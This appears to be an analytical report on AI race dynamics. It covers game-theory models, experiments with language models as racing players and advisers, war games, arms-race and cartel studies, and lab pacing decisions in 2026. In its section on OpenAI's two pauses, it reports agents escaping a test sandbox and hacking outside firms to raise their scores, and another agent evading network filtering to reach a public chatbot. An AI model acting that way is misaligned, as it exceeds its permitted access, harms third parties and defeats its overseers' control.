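| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on average, but it hardly responded to its rival's last move, which carried only 7 per cent of the weight. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did but chose Unsafe far less often. People also varied more from one another than the models did. When the researchers sorted all the players by their first five rounds, they found eleven common patterns of play. The human sample included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

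Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. Since its overall rate was 33 per cent, it must have mostly chosen Safe at 60 too. The table of expected points shows that this is the best policy for two players who will both do the same thing. The model also responded to danger much more sharply than people did, although we can't infer from this that it calculated the expected points.

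Instructions affected the models' play more than any of these factors. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human volunteers' measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

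Predictions of company behavior made with these models would therefore mostly reflect the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. The results are more relevant to a future in which companies let AI agents make some of these decisions. What a company told its agent about risk might then matter more than what its rival did. The audit covered only Qwen, so we don't know how well the newer and larger models followed the race.

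Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. These results don't support a simple rule that more competitors mean more danger, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of companies, because adding companies also changed the payoffs for each round and lengthened the prompt.

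### Language models as advisers

Companies and governments may also ask language models for advice about a race. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of a simple game. In one, the chief machine-learning officer of a fictional company has an AI system that will run power grids, logistics and financial routing. A competitor is weeks from launching something similar, and the officer must decide whether to finish the safety work or rush the release. In another, two rival defence ministers choose whether to limit autonomous weapons. In a third, two AI companies each consider quietly loosening their safeguards against misuse.

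A model reads the story from each side separately, and the researchers combine its two answers. Every scenario is a one-shot game with no hidden information, so both sides know the payoffs and neither can respond to the other's move.

On average, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, with a range from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. An adviser that cared only about its client's payoff would never recommend cooperation in this game. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection 91 per cent of the time on average, so the story must have moved many of them towards cooperation.

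Both sides cooperated in 57 per cent of the stag hunts. Five of the 15 models cooperated less often in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, although a stag hunt gives each side more reason to cooperate. GPT-5.2, for example, cooperated in 31 per cent of stag hunts and 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. This suggests that these models were not simply following the incentives, but the two games also used different stories, which may account for some of the difference.

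The 47 per cent figure can't serve as an estimate for AI races because it also covers medical trials and election manipulation, and Cobben and colleagues break their results down by game, not by subject. The benchmark also can't settle whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.1 picked the games that could describe each of 604 risks, an average of three per risk, and then wrote a separate scenario for each game. In the scenario about rushing a release, the company does best if it is the only one to rush, because GPT-5.1 wrote it that way.

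The main scores also apply only when both sides consult the same model. If they consult different ones, as rival governments might well do, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas falls by 13 percentage points on average, because one model may recommend cooperation while the other recommends defection.

Cobben and colleagues then added promises, contracts, payments and other devices to the stories and tested six models. Adding a mediator helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62 per cent. But the mediator privately recommended the cooperative action to each side, so the models may just have been following its suggestion.

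Promises could also backfire. In the game of Chicken, each side does best by pushing ahead while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. When each side received a message that the other intended to give way, both pushed ahead in 26 per cent of cases, up from 6 per cent. With a binding contract instead of the message, the figure was 38 per cent. A believable promise of restraint helps only if the listener's best reply is restraint too. In a race with the payoffs of Chicken, a lab that announced a pause could encourage its rival to speed up.

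### War games with secret moves

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes war games in which players could act in secret. The game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams, which play the United States, China and two technology companies. The teams compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, which represents two years, a team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. All the teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

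The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams could hide their actions, their research or both, and deception was common. A company might sign a treaty that banned further advances until the safety research was complete, then carry on in secret.

In a few games, the parties agreed to slow development or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. Models with slow detection predict this, because a party that can make rapid progress before anyone notices has the most to gain from cheating. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built up trust over several years and agreed on rigorous verification, but players rarely prioritised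 auditing the companies.

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. This fits the one-shot models in which seeing a close rival makes a team less careful, but it may also be that a published breakthrough lets every company take the next step at once. However, the facilitators found that a military build-up could be less destabilising than a cyber build-up, and suggest that this may be because armies grow in public while cyber capabilities can grow in secret. They also mention that players seemed to regard cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms.

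Sabotage was also common. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from completing its AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the prospect of such an attack is supposed to make the leader hold back, but in these games it did not. Stolen research could also change who was ahead in the final turn, often with destabilising results. The games are still a poor test of deterrence, because when a threat works there is no attack for a facilitator to remember.

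Elections weakened agreements in a way the two-player models leave out. The United States team faced an election every two turns. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the players usually portrayed the change as a break with earlier commitments, so other teams could no longer rely on those commitments. In a repeated game, this has the same effect as a lower chance of another round, because a government has less reason to honour a deal that its partner may soon abandon.

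No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and some worked on it. The format may partly explain this result. The games averaged less than five hours each, so players could see the end coming, and a team that waited in the last turn had no later rounds in which to benefit from waiting. Players also weren't risking their real reputations or lives, and they may have wanted to see what would happen.

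The game's rules also made some of the findings more likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies usually outpaced governments, but they designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. They also gave teams their own victory conditions and describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, which makes cooperation harder than it would be if everyone expected to gain from cooperating.

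The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth author. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, and the five games held at conferences drew on the effective altruism community, which takes a particular interest in AI risk. Such players may know more about the subject than most officials, but they also bring shared expectations about how a race will go.

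Such games are most useful to governments and companies for finding ways a plan could fail. A negotiator who has watched a signatory continue its research in secret during a game may write a better treaty. But researchers can't estimate how likely an event is in the world from how often it happened in a game. They also can't tell from these games how much harm secrecy did, because teams could hide their moves in all of them. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same game with secret actions allowed in some sessions and banned in others. To separate the effects of hidden moves from those of hidden capability, they would also need some sessions in which teams could see each other's moves but not how advanced each other's AI was, and others in which teams could see how advanced the AI was but not the moves.

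## How observed behaviour could tell the models apart

Researchers can't rerun the AI race with secret moves banned, as they can a war game, so they have to infer which model fits from what companies and governments do. A race by itself is poor evidence for any one model, because racing is an equilibrium in several. It is the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at any discount factor, and of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* at any deployment lag.

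Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that labs are in a one-shot dilemma, where they always race, or in a repeated game, where they race half the time. Seeing them race raises the probability of the one-shot dilemma only from 50 to 67 per cent, while seeing them hold back would rule it out. A lasting race is strong evidence only against models that predict it cannot happen, such as the one in *Racing to Ruin* when rational firms see each other's moves immediately.

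Restraint can be ambiguous too. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, point out that if firms detect cheating perfectly and the threat of punishment works, no firm ever has to carry it out. When firms have divided a market by region and would retaliate at once against any poacher, nobody poaches, and an outsider sees only a set of regional monopolies. Similarly, two labs that hold back because each fears the other's response look the same as two labs that would hold back anyway. When the hazard is high enough, Fudenberg and Koh's model has an equilibrium of the second kind, in which each firm keeps to the speed of safety whatever it learns about its rival.

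The payoffs are also hard to observe. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two Unsafe players earned more in every round than two Safe ones, a pattern that game theorists call Deadlock. Someone who saw only these earnings would have missed the dilemma, which appeared only in the expected totals when the risk of a setback was high enough.

### Reacting to a rival, or growing anyway

Students of arms races have struggled with this problem for a century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, then

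d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* "fatigue", the drag from a country's own spending, and *g* and *h* are constant grievances. (This *g* is not the speed of safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model.) Arms settle at a fixed level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and grow without limit if it is smaller.

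In Richardson's model, two equally armed countries with no grievances, reaction coefficients of 0.3 a year and fatigue coefficients of 0.2 each increase their arms by 0.3 − 0.2, or 10 per cent a year. Two countries that ignore each other would produce the same figures if their arms industries each pushed spending up by 10 per cent a year. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two alliances' military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model, but domestic pressures alone, or a common response to a third country, could also have produced it. Likewise, AI labs that expand their computing power at the same rate may be racing, or each may be spending its investors' money on chips that keep getting better.

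An outside shock to one side would distinguish the two explanations. If a banking crisis forced one country to cut its arms by 10 units, the growth of a reacting neighbour's arms would immediately fall by 3 units a year, while the growth of an indifferent neighbour's arms would not change.

When researchers looked for such reactions, they often found none. *Arms Race Modeling* (Majeski and Jones, 1981) examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races, and found that in most of them each side's spending was independent of the other's. According to Smith, most surveys find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

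For the superpowers, the answer depends on what one measures. The Soviet Union appears to have been increasing its spending whatever the United States did if one looks only at budgets, but racing to catch up if one looks at stocks of weapons. What each side believed about the other also matters. Wohlstetter (1974) examined 51 predictions about Soviet deployments that two US defence secretaries had presented to Congress. After the brief "missile gap" scare, American officials regularly underestimated how large the Soviet offensive forces would become, although the accepted view was that they overestimated them. If the United States was reacting, it was reacting to its own estimates, so a researcher who compares actual forces could miss the reaction.

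Smith adds that the model is vague enough for researchers to keep changing the measures, time lags and control variables until the results confirm what they already believed. Looking at rivals in pairs can also mislead. With reactions of 0.3 and fatigue of 0.4, two equal countries would gradually disarm, but three such countries, each reacting to both others, would increase their arms by 20 per cent a year.

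Even a reliable estimate of *k* would not reveal a country's motive. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government might match its rival's build-up out of fear, as in a stag hunt, or to punish the rival into returning to an agreement. These motives should lead to different behaviour later, since a government that is punishing should stop once its rival has returned to the agreement.

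### Price wars that nobody started

Economists who study cartels have a theory of such punishments. In Green and Porter's model, several firms sell the same product. Each sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, and the price also moves with changes in demand that nobody observes directly. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they all switch for a fixed number of periods to the output they would choose in a one-shot game, then restrict output again.

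No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out because weak demand can push the price below the trigger. The firms know that their rivals haven't cheated, but they fight anyway because each would be tempted to overproduce if low prices went unpunished. Once a war has begun, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

The repeated dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how long a punishment must last. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and each lab judges its rival only by an unreliable signal, such as how impressive the latest release looks. The signal raises an alarm in 5 per cent of rounds when both labs pace and in 50 per cent when one of them races. After an alarm, both race for *n* rounds and then go back to pacing. Keeping to this plan is worth

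1/(1 − δ) + (3 − 1)/(1 − δ + 0.05(δ − δⁿ⁺¹)).

A lab that races whenever it should be pacing gets 5 instead of 3 in each of those rounds, but its chance of triggering a punishment rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If punishments last three rounds, cheating is worth 28.0 in total and pacing 27.8, so the plan fails because each lab does better by cheating. If they last four rounds, cheating is worth 25.7 and pacing 27.3, so the plan works. Even then, false alarms trigger punishments, and the labs spend a sixth of all rounds racing although neither has ever cheated. An outsider who looked only at those rounds would see an ordinary race.

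Green and Porter therefore reject the common view that repeated price wars show firms trying and failing to form a cartel. They also think imperfect information helps researchers, because punishment then sometimes happens and leaves traces in the data.

### A test on a railway cartel

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for those traces in the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. He had 328 weeks of data on prices and shipments, from 1880 to 1886. Each year, when the ice on the Great Lakes melted, ships took some of the traffic, which changed the demand for rail independently of how the railways treated each other. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost alone explained the prices. He estimated that price wars took up about 28 per cent of the weeks.

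This showed that the cartel switched between high and low prices, but not that the price wars began in the way Green and Porter described. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested what triggered them. Wars were more likely after demand was unexpectedly low or one railway had an unusually large share of the traffic. But these effects were only marginally significant, and Ellison notes in later lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, that they were too weak to deter cheating. He also found signs of secret price cuts. The cartel may have been badly designed, or Ellison may have missed a stronger trigger or misdated the start of the wars.

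Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added data on grain prices. They found that the cartel became unstable after unexpected changes in the New York price of grain, but not after unusual movements in market shares. This fits the idea that a shock from outside the cartel can start a price war even if no member has cheated. The direction of the shock matters, however, because a rival theory also predicts price wars. According to *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Green and Porter expect them when demand is unusually low, while Rotemberg and Saloner expect them when demand is unusually high and there is more to gain by cheating. Ellison found little evidence for Rotemberg and Saloner's theory.

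Even the dates of the price wars are uncertain. Reports in the trade press and the *Chicago Tribune* imply 125 weeks of instability, but a Senate report of 1893 implies only 77. The price data are official rates, which would not show secret discounts.

Rule changes offer another kind of test. Cai, Stiegert and Koontz (2011) compared the profit margins of American beef packers before and after price reporting became compulsory in 2001. Ellison's slides describe a similar study, by Wang, of petrol stations in Perth. From January 2001, stations there had to give the government the next day's price by 2 p.m., so they could no longer follow a rival's increase within hours. The rule disrupted a regular cycle of price rises and cuts, but the cycle returned within four months, and average markups hardly changed after the first few weeks. A study that stopped after a month would have overestimated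 the rule's effect.

### Signs to look for in AI

The models in the earlier sections disagree about five things that an observer of AI companies or governments could in principle check.

| Sign | One-shot dilemma or safety contest | Stag hunt | Repeated game, moves seen promptly | Repeated game, moves seen late or unclearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals match a slowdown | No | Yes, if they expect it to last | Yes, though a follower may catch up first | Only after they learn of it, and if they trust it |
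| Restraint depends on what rivals do | No | Yes | Yes at middling danger; not necessarily at high danger | Yes, but it rests on signals that can mislead |
| A narrowing gap cuts safety effort | Yes, if rivals know each other's capability | No general prediction | No; a leader waits more readily for a close follower | It can, if a short secret burst would take the lead |
| Better monitoring of conduct changes behaviour | No | Only by reassuring a doubtful rival | Little, since rivals already see each other's moves | Usually towards restraint; at medium trust, sometimes away from it |
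| Punishment follows a defection, then restraint returns | No | Rivals may start racing, with no plan to return | Yes in some equilibria; under grim trigger, restraint never returns | Yes, and sometimes without any defection |

The two right-hand columns describe repeated games in which the players have reached an equilibrium with restraint. If players in a repeated game are in a racing equilibrium, they will behave much as the one-shot column describes. Finding the signs in the right-hand columns would therefore be good evidence for a repeated game, but not finding them would be weak evidence against one.

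The gap between rivals is especially informative because the models predict opposite effects. When capabilities are public, a close rival makes the leader less careful in the one-shot contest by Armstrong and colleagues, but more willing to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. To test these predictions, a researcher would need to measure a lab's safety effort over time, and counting its safety publications would be a poor substitute.

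Matching is easier to see but also easier to misread. A follower that keeps racing after the leader slows is not necessarily acting in bad faith, because in the pacing equilibrium the follower also catches up first. The test is what it does after that. Two labs may also slow down together because of an alarming discovery or a chip shortage that affects both. The best evidence would come from slowdowns that affect only one lab, such as those caused by a court order or a failed training run, because they would provide the kind of independent variation that melting ice gave Porter.

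### Why the AI record is harder to read

Such cases will be rare, because only a few companies and two governments are near the front. Suppose rivals would match a slowdown 70 per cent of the time in a repeated game with restraint, and slow down by coincidence 30 per cent of the time in a one-shot dilemma. An observer who began with even odds would be 70 per cent confident of the repeated game after one matched slowdown and 93 per cent confident after three, provided the three were independent. Four labs slowing down in the same week for the same reason would count as only one case.

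The record is also short, and the game is changing. Green and Porter's test requires a stable industry, firms that choose only how much to produce, and public information about everything except each firm's own output. AI companies choose their speed, safety work, release dates and how much to disclose, and the danger and the value of a lead may change from year to year. A lab that speeds up may be punishing a rival, or it may think a lead has become more valuable.

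Outsiders mostly see released models, which reflect decisions companies made months earlier. If a lab takes six months to release what it has built, everything it had released by early December 2026 was built before its chief executive endorsed a slower pace in September. Its releases so far would look the same whether or not it had slowed down. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay, and researchers could compare behaviour before and after the evaluators start work, as with the beef packers. However, the researchers would need records from before the start date, and a company that knew the evaluators were coming might change its behaviour early.

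Companies' statements about their own restraint are easier to collect but harder to use as evidence, because a lab that plans to race has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest one. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics, among them the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A lab that wanted such protection would also call for a slowdown. A lab's statements would be better evidence if they committed it to giving something up, such as computing power, whether or not its rivals followed.

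## What companies have done

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed training its next one. Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of the signs in the last section than promises are, although most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

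In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. The revision allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

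This clause makes OpenAI's restraint depend on what its rivals do, but it works differently from grim trigger. A grim-trigger threat deters a rival by making it worse off, whereas looser safeguards at OpenAI would hurt a careless rival only if they helped OpenAI compete. If every lab but one had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the remaining lab. This would add no danger in Polborn's model, because the loosest restrictions alone determine the chance of catastrophe. If every lab's precautions matter, the danger would rise considerably, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from making the adjustment.

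OpenAI can also rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as OpenAI's own approach to severe risks, which can go beyond what the law requires. In August 2026 OpenAI told the news site Axios that a rewrite was under way.

Anthropic has revised its promises several times. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for each level of risk before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under its third level of protections without defining the fourth as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June it became the first leading lab to call explicitly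 for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A lab might take this position in a stag hunt because it doubted its rivals, or in a prisoner's dilemma because it wanted an enforceable agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that one firm's credible commitment to safety would slow its competitors. Anthropic's history is also a poor test of that prediction, because rivals have little reason to rely on a policy that Anthropic can change.

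Anthropic may have had less strategic reasons for its February decision. It may have wanted to reassure investors, or it may have doubted it would keep its promise and wanted to withdraw it before a court or a critic could hold the company to it. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot observe what the company believes, so they could not tell whether it had broken this promise.

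### Shorter tests and unreleased models

The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. If competition was the reason, OpenAI behaved as Armstrong and colleagues predict when rivals know they are close. But the evidence comes from unnamed people at one company, and shorter tests are not always worse.

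By August 2026, OpenAI was putting more into safety even though competition had not eased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A model in which close competition always reduces safety would not predict this increase. But the danger had also become more obvious by then, so comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of competition.

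Outsiders, including rivals, can also misjudge how close the labs are, because the labs' best models are not on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

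These cases confirm that the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model exists, but we can't tell from them how long it is, because the lag starts when a lab builds an AI system, not when it announces it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

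In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued with smaller ones. It announced these steps on 18 August and released Astra 16 days later.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that should have been searching a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on 1 October, after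 11 days.

During this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any such frontier training run. A standing requirement like this could slow a lab for longer than an 11-day pause. In November, OpenAI set out its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* and acknowledged that they would delay releases, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

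No rival announced a slowdown in response to either pause. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, so Anthropic was not replying to it, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents the two companies as being in a contest.

Each pause began with trouble at one lab, so it could have been a good test of whether rivals match a slowdown if it had lasted longer. OpenAI described the two-week stop in the past tense when it announced it in August, and IANS reported the September pause only four days before it ended. A rival would have had to learn of the pause, decide that it would last and stop its own work within days. The lack of a response is therefore only weak evidence for a one-shot dilemma.

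OpenAI may have stopped when its rivals had not because much of the harm from its incidents fell on OpenAI itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a disaster ends both firms' profits whoever causes it, so a firm that is level with its rival gains no safety by slowing down alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that a lab that races has a 15 per cent chance of an accident that lowers its own payoff by 10 and leaves its rival's unchanged. This risk reduces the lab's average payoff from racing by 1.5.

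| Private accident risk of 15% | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| Lab A races | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, so it is an equilibrium for one lab to pause while the other carries on. If the chance of an accident rises above 20 per cent, each lab does better to pause whatever the other does, and if it falls below 10 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So a company can have good reason to pause alone after an accident even if it would normally race, and its pause need not give rivals a reason to pause too.

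Other pressures on OpenAI fit this explanation. Several senior safety staff had left before the August pause, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that expected lawsuits would also want a record showing that it had acted. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

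### Who asked for a slower pace

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, two of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous.

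Individual employees signed the letter, and their signatures do not bind their employers, although Axios later wrote that all the leading companies had signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown that summer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this distinction was one of the letter's key features. It let people sign even if they disagreed about whether the time to slow down had come.

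The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one lab from slowing down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Most of them sacrificed little by signing, and supporting a future agreement did not require anyone to give up a lead now.

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to go further by immediately setting up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

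Amodei's essay appeared eight days later. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators with employee-like access. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Of the three, only Altman promised a specific change at his own company.

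| Company | What its leader said in September | What it has announced since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow the growth of capabilities; admit evaluators | Evaluators since October; next model's training delayed by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Pace the frontier; admit evaluators with employee-like access | An 11-day pause after an incident; four evaluators with limited access |
| Google DeepMind | The direction is correct | No slowdown |
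| xAI | Amodei is right | No slowdown |

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety work by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

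Amodei argued that a six-week delay is long when only a few months separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up half its lead. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

A leader that slows down while others catch up behaves like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The next question is whether the followers slow down once they are level, and nobody outside the labs will be able to tell until well into 2027. The delay also cannot be counted as a response to OpenAI's pauses. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and in September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The attack may therefore have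 led both companies to slow down independently.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next ones. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model is immediately used to build its successor, and in the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes 90 days and can't begin until the previous one is finished, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by 13 per cent. Waits of 60 and 90 days would slow it by 40 and 50 per cent. If a generation took only 30 days, even the 14-day wait would slow progress by nearly a third, so the rule matters most if AI research becomes much faster.

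Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. A model that staff cannot use cannot speed up their research, but if only customers have to wait, research can continue at full speed while rivals see less of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a pause in releases lengthens the deployment lag, which makes it harder for firms to sustain restraint unless someone inside reports what they are building.

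Some of what Anthropic is doing would also suit a company that cared only about profit. For example, its new high-security computing clusters protect its models and research secrets from theft. Anthropic also had reason to want good publicity, because it had gone public earlier in November and its shares had since fallen below their offer price. But a listed company could face legal claims if it misled investors about its training schedule, so the announcement is more credible than an ordinary promise.

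### A safety agreement or a cartel

Coordinated pacing may also be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and The Business Times noted in September that nobody knew whether enforcers would allow such an agreement on AI. Amodei has asked for a waiver so that labs in democratic countries can agree on limits, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The lack of an agreement so far is therefore weak evidence that the companies do not want one.

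Critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply, and might also hold back freely available models that compete with Anthropic's. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it; a rule that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader.

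The companies' lobbying gives some support to this suspicion. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Amodei's proposals fit the suspicion less well. He opposes using AI legislation to weaken companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would be more likely to ask for immunity in return.

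The restraint could be real even if the motives were selfish. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms that care only about profit can still keep to a safe pace. But if a cartel and a safety agreement each delayed new models by a year, the public would get very different results. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know what the companies did with the year, and whether they also held back models that were already safe enough to sell.

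### What evaluators can see

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Rivals can use a finding like this to judge how quickly Anthropic is moving, and restraint in a repeated game depends on that kind of information. The same finding may also worry rivals into speeding up.

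OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of them has the task of reporting whether OpenAI has slowed down.

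Their access also falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

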